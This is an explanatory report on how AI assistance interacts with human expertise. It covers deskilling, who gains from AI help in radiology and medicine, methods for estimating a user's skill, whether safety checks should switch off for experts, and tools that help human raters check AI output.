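In non-binding guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airlines to permit and encourage flying by hand. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) suggests flying the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and perhaps the whole flight. The captain should decide when, taking into account the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA warns against fixed quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats the main point, that airlines should identify suitable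 opportunities for pilots to fly by hand.

In medicine, practice without AI could lead to missed diagnoses. Suppose an endoscopist finds adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients alone and 33 with AI, but would find them in only 22 alone if they always used AI. Doing every tenth colonoscopy without AI to keep the skill means missing adenomas in one extra patient out of every 200. Losing the skill means missing them in 6 more patients out of every 100, but only when the AI is unavailable. On these invented figures, practice is worthwhile if the AI is unavailable for more than about one colonoscopy in 12, which would be very unreliable software. But if losing the skill also meant finding adenomas in one fewer patient per 100 with AI, practice would be worthwhile even if the AI never failed.

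In other jobs, people can practise without giving up the AI's help. A radiologist can practise on every scan by reading it before looking at the AI's marks, as the Royal College proposes for trainees. Doctors can also practise on old cases with known answers, as pilots do in simulators. This takes time, but it puts nobody at risk and shows the doctors what they missed.

The Polish study casts doubt on whether practice without AI is enough to preserve skill. The endoscopists worked without AI almost half of the time, far more than any airline requires of its pilots, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, occasional sessions without it may do little to change how carefully people look. The Norwegian results hint that a longer break might work better, but nobody has compared the two approaches. Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right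 now".

Some skills may not be worth the effort of keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade, an executive at an American hospital system, recalls worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, Chehade says, they no longer need to, because surgeons can treat many of those complications without open surgery. In the meantime, though, patients with complications still needed a surgeon who could perform it.

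## Can expertise be measured well enough to decide who gets help?

A hospital that wanted to give AI help only to the doctors who gain from it would have to identify them in advance. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists and found that experience did not predict who would gain, although beginners gained more than experts in many of the studies above.

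The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, some with AI and some without. For each X-ray, they gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that the patient had each of 15 findings, such as a rib fracture or a collapsed lung. The researchers measured error as the number of points between a radiologist's answer and a reference answer from a panel of specialists. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI cut one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and raised another's by 1.3.

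The half of the radiologists who gained most improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half's errors grew by 0.36. A perfect way of choosing would have separated these two groups. The researchers tried to predict which group each radiologist belonged to from three facts: whether they had more than six years' experience, specialised in chest imaging, and had used AI tools before. The radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the others improved by 0.09.

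Unassisted performance also did not reliably predict which radiologists the AI would help, either across all 15 findings or on any one of them. A skill test could predict who would do well with AI, because radiologists who made small errors alone also made small errors with it.

The AI's accuracy on a case mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, it reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, it increased them by 16.8 points. A hospital might therefore do better to identify which cases the AI gets wrong than which doctors need its help.

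### How luck can look like skill

Yu and colleagues might easily have reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose that 100 radiologists are equally good, with a true average error of 10, and that AI makes no difference to any of them. On a short test without AI, half are lucky and score 8, and the other half are unlucky and score 12. When they take the test again with AI, both halves average 10, because their luck on the first test doesn't carry over. AI will appear to have cut the errors of the seemingly weak radiologists by 2 points and raised those of the seemingly strong ones by 2.

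This is regression to the mean. People who get an extreme score partly through luck tend to score closer to the average next time. Measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another avoids the problem. In the example, the radiologists who were unlucky on the first set would average 10 on the second both with and without AI, so the apparent benefit would disappear.

When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unassisted error seemed to bring an extra 0.357 points of benefit, and the relationship was statistically significant. When they used separate cases, it was no longer significant. The table divides the radiologists' unassisted errors into five equal ranges. A minus sign means that errors were larger with AI.

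| Unassisted error | Apparent benefit, same cases | Benefit, separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Second | +0.08 | −0.21 |
| Middle | +0.66 | +0.59 |
| Fourth | +0.98 | +0.30 |
| Highest | +0.41 | −0.42 |

Any study that ranks people by a test and then measures their improvement from that same test has this problem, and the reanalysis of the British mammography trial may have had it too. Studies that sort people by job title or years of experience avoid it, because bad luck on a test doesn't affect either one, but those measures have other faults.

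### Later evidence on who gains

The main challenge to Yu and colleagues comes from the same data. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, included all 227 radiologists from the project's three experiments, converted each probability into a yes or no, and scored it as right or wrong. AI raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Less accurate radiologists gained more, but the relationship narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.052).

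Martin then considered calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time is well calibrated. Accuracy and calibration both mattered when analyzed together. A radiologist whose accuracy was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) below average gained about 0.7 points more than an average one, and a radiologist whose calibration was one standard deviation better than average gained about 0.5 points more.

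This makes sense if less accurate radiologists have more mistakes to correct but are often too confident to accept the corrections. The two tendencies would then partly offset each other in analyses of accuracy alone. By Martin's figures, a radiologist with average calibration would gain about 1.2 points from AI if their accuracy were below average, and nothing if it were above average.

The finding is tentative. Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and neither trait was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match the earlier study's sample. Even if the finding holds up, the hospital would have to measure both traits in each doctor to predict a difference of about a point.

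Martin took the idea from *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2026), which Martin co-wrote. In the paper's experiment, members of the public judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most from AI. The researchers estimate that if everyone judged their own ability correctly, AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much as it does now.

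In medicine, the evidence leans slightly towards larger gains for non-experts. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Nine found that AI improved experts' and non-experts' performance about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more.

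Some of the disagreement comes from how studies define an expert. Most used years of experience or level of training, with different cutoffs. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of research on finding lung nodules, warns that studies define "junior" so inconsistently that readers should not conclude juniors gain more from AI. One study in that review counted a radiologist with five years' experience as senior, while Yu and colleagues would have put the same person in their less experienced half.

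Who benefits most from AI help also depends on the task. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports that the gains from a language model's suggestions shrank as readers' experience grew. But in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality*, a small study of heart ultrasound, AI guidance improved the images taken by experienced users but not those taken by novices. The researchers suspect that the novices could not yet handle the probe well enough to follow the guidance. People may need some skill before they can use a given kind of help, so a rule that gives the most help to the least skilled could give it to people who can't yet use it.

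Skill with the tool may also matter more than Yu and colleagues found. In the experiment described in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), AI help lowered accuracy by 12 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work and by 9 points among the 78 who had. When the AI abstained on some cases, the experienced group regained all the accuracy it had lost, while the other group regained only 3 of its 12 points. The grouping relied on a single yes-or-no question, which is a crude measure, but the clinicians who answered yes were the ones abstention helped most.

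### Job titles and self-ratings

Employers already know people's job titles and years of service, and people can't easily fake either. But a title reflects training in a whole field, while assistants help with particular tasks. In the mammography study by Goh and colleagues, senior residents working alone caught slightly fewer cancers than junior residents. An assistant that based its help on rank would have given the seniors less, even though they were no better at finding cancer on their own and gained more from the assistance.

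Another option is to ask people how good they are, but those who most need help may be the least likely to say they need it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a 1999 study by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, in which the worst-performing quarter of participants thought, on average, that they had done better than 62% of people. They had actually done better than about 12%.

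Part of that gap is probably regression to the mean again, since some people in the bottom quarter had a bad day and rated themselves by how they usually do. But few people would accept that luck explains all 50 points, and an assistant that relied on self-ratings would still remove help from many people who needed it.

Working with help makes self-ratings less accurate. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support that they won't have in the test. AI seems to have the same effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people using AI scored about 3 points higher than they otherwise would have, but overestimated their scores by about 4. Experienced programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

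Self-ratings carry some information. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three similar shares, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. People who rated their own investment expertise lower seemed more easily swayed, though the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. If so, a designer could at least use a rough question about experience to identify who is likely to accept bad advice.

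### Quick tests, past results and behaviour

Kalyuga and Sweller's test is meant to be quick enough to use during a lesson. It briefly shows the learner a problem and asks for the first step towards the solution. Given 3*x* − 5 = 7, a beginner might write 3*x* = 7 + 5, someone with more practice 3*x* = 12, and someone fluent *x* = 4. The more steps people skip, the more of the method they must have stored as a single chunk. In Kalyuga's studies, the scores agreed closely with those from full tests, which took several times as long.

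The method suits school algebra because the steps are well known. Such a test would be much harder to write for contract negotiation, where two good lawyers might start in different places. It also measures skill only at the kind of problem it includes, although under the theory, help should depend on that specific skill.

At work, past results are a natural substitute for a test. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted agents by their average customer rating before the company introduced its AI tool. The lowest-rated group then used the tool in 39.3% of cases and the highest-rated group in 18.3%. Averaging ratings from hundreds of conversations removes much of the effect of luck, and lower-rated agents seem to have chosen more help without anyone assigning it.

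The agents' ratings reflected their own skill only until the AI tool arrived. After that, a good rating might have come from the agent, the AI or both. A firm that wants to use past results has to save them before it introduces AI, and those results go out of date from then on.

People also vary a lot from one case to the next. *Bridging the experience gap*, a study of anaesthetists, lets us work out how many cases a fair record would need. Apart from the gap between the study's groups, lasting differences between people accounted for only 40% of the variation in their accuracy scores. The rest came from the particular case or from chance. If an employer averages each person's scores over *n* cases, the share that reflects the person is:

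122 / (122 + 180 / *n*)

Here 122 is the variance (a measure of spread) between people and 180 is the variance from everything else. One case gives 40%, six cases give 80%, and it takes 14 to pass 90%. Fourteen cases is manageable for a common problem, but if a finding appears in one X-ray out of 50, a radiologist would have to read about 700 X-rays to see it 14 times.

Researchers in robotics have tried to get more information out of each task by judging every action. Milliken and Hollinger's robot updated its estimate of a driver's skill once per map, whereas Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues, in *Incremental Estimation of Users’ Expertise Level*, update theirs after every move. Their participants filled a tray with parts from stacked containers in a simulation, using as few moves as possible. A planning program worked out how many moves each option would leave to the end. The researchers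 then assumed that:

probability of a move ∝ exp(−*β* × moves needed to finish if the person makes it)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The number *β* is the person's expertise. When *β* is zero, they choose at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably they choose the best move.

To illustrate the formula, suppose that the best move leaves a total of 10 moves, a pointless one 11 and a mistake 12. A novice with a *β* of 0.5 makes the best move 51% of the time and the mistake 19% of the time. An expert with a *β* of 2 makes the best move 87% of the time and the mistake less than 2% of the time. Seeing the best move therefore raises the odds that the player is the expert by a factor of only 1.7, while seeing the mistake raises the odds that the player is the novice by a factor of about 12. A few mistakes are enough to identify a novice, but identifying an expert takes a long run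 of good moves.

In a test with 28 people, the method could tell novices from experts after, on average, a third of the novices' errors, which is early enough to offer help during the task. But the software needed the best possible plan from every position, and a machine with those plans could do the job itself. In most office work, nobody has such plans.

### What a language model can infer from a conversation

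A chatbot can judge a user's expertise only from what the user types. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o questions from academic and school science tests and asked it to rate the asker's expertise on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or to answer "unknown". They repeated each question five times and scored the agreement between the five answers from 0 (no better than chance) to 100 (perfect). With a plain request, GPT-4o scored 41 on the academic questions and 31 on the school ones.

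Some of the more elaborate methods scored higher, but often only because the model kept outputting "unknown". That is a sensible output, since a professor and a student might type the same question, and anyone can paste a question full of technical terms from a website.

Cao and Huang's chatbot estimates users' expertise by asking them a question or two about what they know and how they reason. With an average of 1.2 questions, its accuracy nearly tripled. However, it learned what to ask by practising on users simulated by another language model, with parts of their knowledge hidden to make them act like novices, and real people may be less predictable.

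*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict people's self-rated expertise from how they type as well as what they write. Forty students sent a chatbot 1,270 queries about chemistry, computer science and business, rating their own expertise each time from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). Software recorded the timing of each keystroke, on the theory that people type familiar technical words faster and more evenly.

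| How the software guessed | Average distance from the student's own rating |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 1.16 levels |
| Typing alone | 0.79 |
| Text alone | 0.49 |
| Text and typing | 0.40 |

The improvement over earlier methods is less impressive than it looks. Just over half of the queries came from students who rated themselves novices, so a program that always guessed "novice" would have been off by about 0.95 levels, less than the best earlier method. The new software was also given ten of the same student's earlier queries with their ratings, so it could learn how that student tends to rate themselves. It did worse when the examples came from other people.

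Typing speed can also reflect tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a disability. An assistant that gave someone simpler answers because arthritis slowed their typing would misjudge their expertise and insult them.

The software was predicting students' self-ratings, which Park and colleagues note may not match real proficiency. A follow-up with 16 of the students suggests that it is simpler to ask them directly. On a five-point scale, they rated ordinary answers 3.59 on average, answers adjusted to the software's prediction 3.98, and answers adjusted to what they had said about themselves 4.01. The last two did not differ significantly.

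### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Computer tutors have estimated skill from people's answers for decades, and the best-known method is Bayesian knowledge tracing. It assumes that a person either has a skill or doesn't, and keeps a running probability that they do. It needs four numbers:

- the probability that the person has the skill at the start;
- slip, the chance that someone who has the skill gets a question wrong;
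- guess, the chance that someone who lacks it gets a question right;
- learning, the chance that someone who lacks it acquires it on each question.

Suppose that the starting probability is 0.40, slip is 0.1, guess is 0.2 and learning is 0.15. The person answers a question correctly. The tutor updates its estimate in two steps:

1. It works out how likely a right answer was from someone with the skill (0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36) and from someone without it (0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12). The first is 0.36 out of a total of 0.48, so the probability that the person has the skill rises to 0.75.
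2. It adds the chance that they have just learned it, which is 0.15 of the remaining 0.25. The new estimate is 0.79.

A second right answer raises the estimate to 0.95, a common threshold for treating the skill as mastered. A wrong answer after that would lower it to 0.76.

Now suppose that an AI assistant lets someone who lacks the skill get the question right 70% of the time. The first step becomes 0.36 out of 0.78, because a right answer is now nearly as likely from someone without the skill as from someone with it. The estimate is 0.54 after one right answer and 0.66 after two.

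| | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer without the skill | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Estimate at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After one right answer | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| After two right answers | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Right answers in a row needed to pass 0.95 | 2 | 8 |

If the software ignores the help and treats both answers as the person's own, it will declare mastery at 0.95 even though a third of such people still lack the skill. Even eight right answers may be too few, because the calculation assumes that people learn as much from a question with help as without it, and the studies of finished answers suggest that they often learn less. If they learn nothing from the assisted questions, it takes 14 right answers.

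The anaesthesia study shows that AI help can make it hard to tell experienced doctors from inexperienced ones by their finished work. Senior doctors scored 92 for accuracy, and junior doctors working alone scored 62. Junior doctors with AI scored 86, which was not significantly different from the seniors' score.

The method also depends heavily on its settings. In the logic tutor that Tithi and colleagues built, each student started with a 0.01 probability of knowing a rule of logic, a 0.3 chance of guessing and a 0.01 chance of learning. With those numbers, a student would need to use a rule correctly seven times in a row to pass 0.95, instead of twice. The tutor avoided this problem by comparing each student's estimate for each rule with the average at the same point among 721 earlier students, instead of using a fixed threshold. It gave full weight to the rules that the current problem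 needed and half weight to the others, and offered the harder kind of example to students who were above average after this weighting.

The results are good evidence that an estimate of skill can be useful. Students in this group did better on the final test than those whose tutor chose between problems and examples at random. Both groups got much the same mix of the two, so the advantage probably came from matching the help to the student. But the tutor could check every step of a proof, identify exactly which rules each problem required, and draw on records from seven earlier sections of the course.

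### Skills that change, and people who want a different label

Even an accurate estimate of expertise applies only to the kind of case it was based on. Students in Park and colleagues' study raised their self-ratings as they became familiar with a topic and lowered them when they met something unexpected, sometimes within the same session. A single score for "chemistry" would have been wrong part of the time.

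Estimates also go out of date. In the simple version of knowledge tracing, a person who has acquired a skill never loses it. If someone passes the test in January and then uses AI for everything, they produce no more unassisted answers, so in December the software's estimate that they have the skill will still be 0.95. If 2% of people who have the skill actually lose it each month, the right estimate would be about 0.75. Nobody knows the true rate for most kinds of work, and the studies of endoscopists show how hard it is to measure.

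Once the label determines what people are allowed to do, they have a reason to influence it. A programmer who wants the assistant to stop explaining can paste in an answer from another AI. A student who wants the answer can pretend to be stuck, as some do with tutors that reveal it after several failed attempts. Cao and Huang's questions would be easy to answer with a second chatbot. Employers can prevent this with supervised tests, but they then lose the main attraction of using software, which was measuring skill in the background.

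### The price of a wrong label

Software that sorts people can make two mistakes. It can remove help from someone who still needs it, or burden a real expert with help they don't. The threshold should depend on which is worse. Let *N* be the cost of removing help from someone who needs it and *E* the cost of leaving it on for someone who doesn't. Removing it is the better bet when:

probability that the person is an expert > *N* / (*N* + *E*)

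If wrongly removing help is as bad as wrongly leaving it on, a 0.5 probability that the user no longer needs help is enough to remove it. The common threshold of 0.95 makes sense only if wrongly removing help is 19 times as bad. For lessons, the meta-analysis of 60 studies gives a threshold of 0.54, because too little support hurt beginners only slightly more than too much hurt advanced students. By that standard, a tutor that waits for 0.95 keeps its support on too long. But where a beginner's mistake could injure someone, even 0.95 may be too low.

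The share of experts among the users also matters. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate the users in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and the model put only 6.8% of them in the top two of five levels. Suppose a test classifies 90% of skilled users and 90% of everyone else correctly. Among 1,000 users, 68 of them skilled, it would correctly label 61 as skilled but also give that label to 93 of the other 932, so 60% of the people it labeled skilled would not be. The same test would give much better results in a hospital department, where most users are skilled.

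Companies may also notice when an assistant underestimates a user's expertise more than when it overestimates it. Palta and colleagues estimated that Copilot's replies assumed more expertise than the user had in 57.4% of conversations and less in 4.2%. Satisfaction was lower when the replies assumed too little knowledge, especially on complex tasks, while users at every level seemed to like expert answers. The satisfaction scores also came from a language model, and the study shows only a correlation. Still, a company that tunes its assistant for satisfaction will hear much more from experts who feel talked down to than from novices who liked an answer they did not understand.

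### What a usable test would need

An employer who wanted to do this properly could run a test along these lines:

1. Choose one narrow kind of task, such as finding nodules on chest scans, and judge only that.
2. Have people do a random sample of cases without AI, and ask how sure they are of each answer. The sample has to include enough of the hard and rare cases.
3. Use a different set of cases to compare their work with and without AI. A test of skill alone can't show who benefits.
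4. Check the software's logs for AI use instead of relying on people's memory. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants' accounts could disagree with the logs.
5. Repeat the test from time to time, and whenever the AI changes.
6. Set the threshold from the costs of the two mistakes, and let people see and challenge their result.

Yu and colleagues recommend something like the third step, measuring each radiologist's response to the AI directly on cases like those they will see at work. Measuring small benefits this way would take far too long. In Martin's data, the gain from AI on a single patient typically varied by about 9.4 points around an average of 0.5. To show that one radiologist gains half a point, the hospital would need a margin of error of about half a point, which takes roughly 1,250 patients, each read with and without AI. Detecting a gain of 5 points would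 take about 14.

Testing individuals is practical where help makes a large difference to them, as it does for beginners in narrow subjects with clear answers, but not for ranking a department of qualified radiologists whose gains differ by a point or so. A hospital would learn more by pooling the radiologists' results to find which kinds of case the AI gets wrong.

A general assistant that only has to choose between a long explanation and a short one can use a much rougher measure of expertise. It can ask what the person already knows, accept the answer, and adjust when they say it guessed wrong. At worst, the person has to skip an explanation or ask for one.

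## Should safety checks and oversight tools switch off for experts?

Someone whom an assistant mistakes for an expert can ask for a longer explanation if the first is too short. But if a hospital's software makes the same mistake about a doctor and stops checking their prescriptions, a prescribing error may go unnoticed until a patient falls ill.

AI can review a person's work, for example by warning a doctor that a dose is ten times the usual one. It can also help a person review another AI's work, for example by looking for evidence for and against each claim in a chatbot's answer. A doctor may feel that their own prescription needs no review. But when an expert reviews a chatbot's answer, the expert is the safeguard, so the only question is which tools help them do it well.

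### Why a good record is not enough

Guidance supplies knowledge that a person lacks, so it becomes redundant once they have learned it. Safety checks also catch slips, which experts make too, and an extra zero on a dose does as much harm when an expert enters it as when a beginner does.

The value of a check depends on the user's skill. Suppose software catches 80% of serious prescribing errors but also gives a false alarm on 5% of correct prescriptions. Each false alarm takes a minute to dismiss.

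| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 20 | 1 |
| Errors the software catches | 16 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | 49 | 50 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 1 in 4 | 1 in 63 |
| Minutes spent on false alarms for each error caught | 3 | 62 |

An expert spends about an hour on the check for each error it catches. That hour is well worth spending to catch a fatal overdose, but not to catch a misspelt name. So the decision to keep the check depends mostly on how much harm an error can do, whereas the decision to withdraw guidance depends on what the person knows.

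A clean record doesn't prove that an expert can do without a safety check. A doctor who makes one serious error per 1,000 prescriptions has a 61% chance of writing 500 in a row without one. To be 95% confident that a doctor's error rate is below one in 1,000, a hospital would need about 3,000 prescriptions in a row with no serious error, and it would have to know that it hadn't missed any. Hospitals often learn of errors through the check itself, so switching it off also removes much of the evidence that the doctor still doesn't need it.

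### Alert fatigue

The best argument for switching a check off is that an expert who gets 62 false alarms for every real one will stop reading them. Hospitals call this alert fatigue. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, cite research in which doctors accepted fewer of a system's recommendations when it produced a lot of them. They also cite a study of radiologists in three departments. In two of these, the radiologists stopped using the AI's results because weighing them against their own was so tiring.

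As Wolczynski and colleagues describe it, this research shows that professionals tune out warnings, but it doesn't show that experts do so sooner than beginners. Experts probably would, since a much smaller share of the warnings they get are correct.

But the hospital can also make the check quieter. Suppose the expert in the table has started to read only one warning in four, so that the check catches 0.2 errors per 1,000 prescriptions instead of 0.8. The hospital then raises the threshold for a warning. The software now flags only half of the errors, but it gives 5 false alarms instead of 50, and the expert reads nine warnings in ten. The check now catches 0.45 errors per 1,000, up from 0.2. The hospital could also keep every warning about a possible overdose and drop those about trivial matters.

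### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether people take more notice of an AI that doesn't comment on everything. The 455 people in their analysis each made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. They picked an option and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer, so the recommendation worked as a check.

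Each decision had four or five options, two of them good, and the AI recommended only good ones. One group got a recommendation every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice when it judged this useful, but they actually withheld advice on two decisions picked at random from the middle of the session, showing only "No advice available." On the last two decisions, everyone saw a recommendation that differed from their own answer.

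| How often people switched to the AI's recommendation | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, last two decisions | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else, last two decisions | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Self-rated experts with a wrong first answer, before the two groups' advice began to differ | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Self-rated experts with a wrong first answer, afterwards | 41.4% | 67.2% |

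Self-rated experts who got advice from the AI every time became less willing to take it, even though it was always sound. Those who sometimes got no advice stayed about as willing as before. Everyone else accepted advice less often when the AI sometimes withheld it, but that difference could be due to chance.

The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest. When the researchers instead sorted people by the accuracy of their first answers, the pattern disappeared. The gaps in the advice therefore mattered to people who believed they were experts, whether or not they were.

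Wolczynski and colleagues think the gaps helped because weighing up advice is tiring. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice (2.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.6). But the researchers estimate that the lower effort accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point difference in acceptance, so something else must explain most of it.

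Annoyance is one possible explanation. On two of the middle decisions, the AI told people in the constant-advice group to switch to the other good option, even if they had already picked a good one. The researchers found no sign that people who faced more disagreement from the AI took less advice later, but only about half of the 115 self-rated experts were in the constant-advice group, so the researchers could easily have missed such an effect.

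The experiment doesn't show that a check should switch off for experts, because the AI withheld advice on particular decisions regardless of who was making them, and everyone still got advice on most decisions. Withholding advice also means the AI can't correct a mistake on that decision. Based on the figures for wrong first answers, an AI that withheld a quarter of its advice at random would correct about 50 of every 100 mistakes by self-rated experts, compared with 41 if it always gave advice. If it withheld more than about 38%, it would correct fewer than 41.

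An AI that withheld the advice least likely to be useful should do better than one that withheld advice at random. But the participants could only gain by taking the advice, because their AI was never wrong. Real AIs make mistakes, so people who are more willing to take advice will also take more bad advice, which can mislead even experienced professionals.

### Hiding the check until the person has judged

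Another option is to run the check on every case but show its result only after the person has committed to an answer. The Royal College of Radiologists wants this for trainees. It may also suit experts, since they do the work first and the software can show nothing when its result matches theirs.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small example of what can happen without this step. Four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI-written critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have pulled the four towards the same score and hidden a disagreement that an editor would want to know about. But this was only one paper, and people who read the same critique might agree for good reasons.

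*EduPanel* (2026), a paper on using AI to grade teaching videos, describes a way to test whether experts pay attention to AI output they see after making their own judgment. Twelve experts first scored the videos without AI, then saw the AI's scores and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong and told them to "verify, don't copy", but didn't mention the planted errors. A hospital could run a similar test on old cases to learn which of its experts still read the safety check.

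However, people who judge first tend to stick to their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on people making decisions with AI. When the AI was right and people disagreed with it, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. A hidden check therefore protects experts from bad advice, but they may also ignore most of the good advice.

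### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues propose giving the final decision to somebody who has no answer to defend. They call their method the hybrid confirmation tree, and it works as follows for a question with two possible answers:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and neither judgement affects the other.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgement decides.

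Suppose that each person is right with probability *a* and the AI with probability *m*, and that they all make their errors independently. The tree reaches the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if just one of them is right and the second person is too:

accuracy = *a* × *m* + *a* × (1 − *m*) × *a* + (1 − *a*) × *m* × *a*

The invented expert from earlier is right 95% of the time and has an AI that is right 85% of the time. With ordinary advice, that expert reached 97% if they could usually tell good advice from bad, and 91% if they couldn't. Two such experts and the same AI would reach 98.3% with the tree, and the second expert would have to weigh in on only 18.5% of cases. In practice the gain would be smaller, because cases that are hard for one of them are often hard for the others.

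Berger and colleagues tested the idea on more than 41,000 existing decisions by 1,229 people on matters such as skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. They combined answers that people had given without AI as the tree would have. On average, the tree was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice, and it was at least slightly better in all ten datasets.

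In five of the datasets, the same people had judged the same cases with and without AI. The researchers divided these people into low, middle and high performers. The table shows the tree's advantage over AI advice, in percentage points, by the performance level of the first and second person.

| First person | Second person of any level | Low performer second | Middle performer second | High performer second |
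|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performer | +8.0 | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle performer | +3.2 | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High performer | +1.9 | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

Even high performers did better in the tree than with advice, unless the second person was a low performer. Berger and colleagues suggest having senior staff break ties, since they would then see only the disputed cases. Experts would be checking other people's work, but the hospital would need to know who its best people are.

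Luck may have distorted these figures. The researchers ranked people by their accuracy without AI, and the tree also uses answers given without AI, so a lucky run could have helped both a person's ranking and the tree. But in at least two of the five datasets, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's prediction, so their luck also carried over into the figures for AI advice. The tree's true advantage for high performers could therefore be larger or smaller than 1.9 points.

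The tree was also 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was wrong, though it was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. The second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time but rejected a wrong one only 47% of the time, probably because people often make mistakes on the same cases as an AI. The AI was right 77% of the time in these datasets, so the gains outweighed the losses. If the same accuracy differences held elsewhere, the tree would be better on average whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

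For safety, though, the average isn't enough, because nobody looks at a case again if the first person and the AI make the same mistake. A hospital worried about a particular rare and disastrous error might want a second person to check every case where it could happen, even when the AI agrees with the first.

The tree needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, which is more than AI advice needs but less than having two people judge every case. It also keeps everyone in practice, because nobody sees the AI's answer before judging. But nobody in the analysis worked this way, and a senior doctor who knows that every case they see is a dispute may judge differently from someone working through an ordinary list.

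### When the expert is checking an AI

AI companies use people's ratings of AI output to train and test their models. Rating gets harder as the models improve, because a rater may know less than the model does. Researchers call the use of AI to help raters "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight", and they have tried tools that find evidence, write critiques or argue both sides of a question.

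The best evidence on how a rater's skill matters comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study. Online workers fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, while individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time.

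The AI fact-checker was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It got only 60.5% of them right, while the majority vote of the raters got 71.3% right. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping raters with the hard sentences. Only showing them the search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly worked. It raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who saw everything did well when the AI was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. With the evidence alone, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy on the whole set.

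By a later round, the same pool of raters had had more practice, and they were now right 82.7% of the time when working alone. The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence cut their odds of a right answer by about 27%, which would lower someone's accuracy from 75% to roughly 69%.

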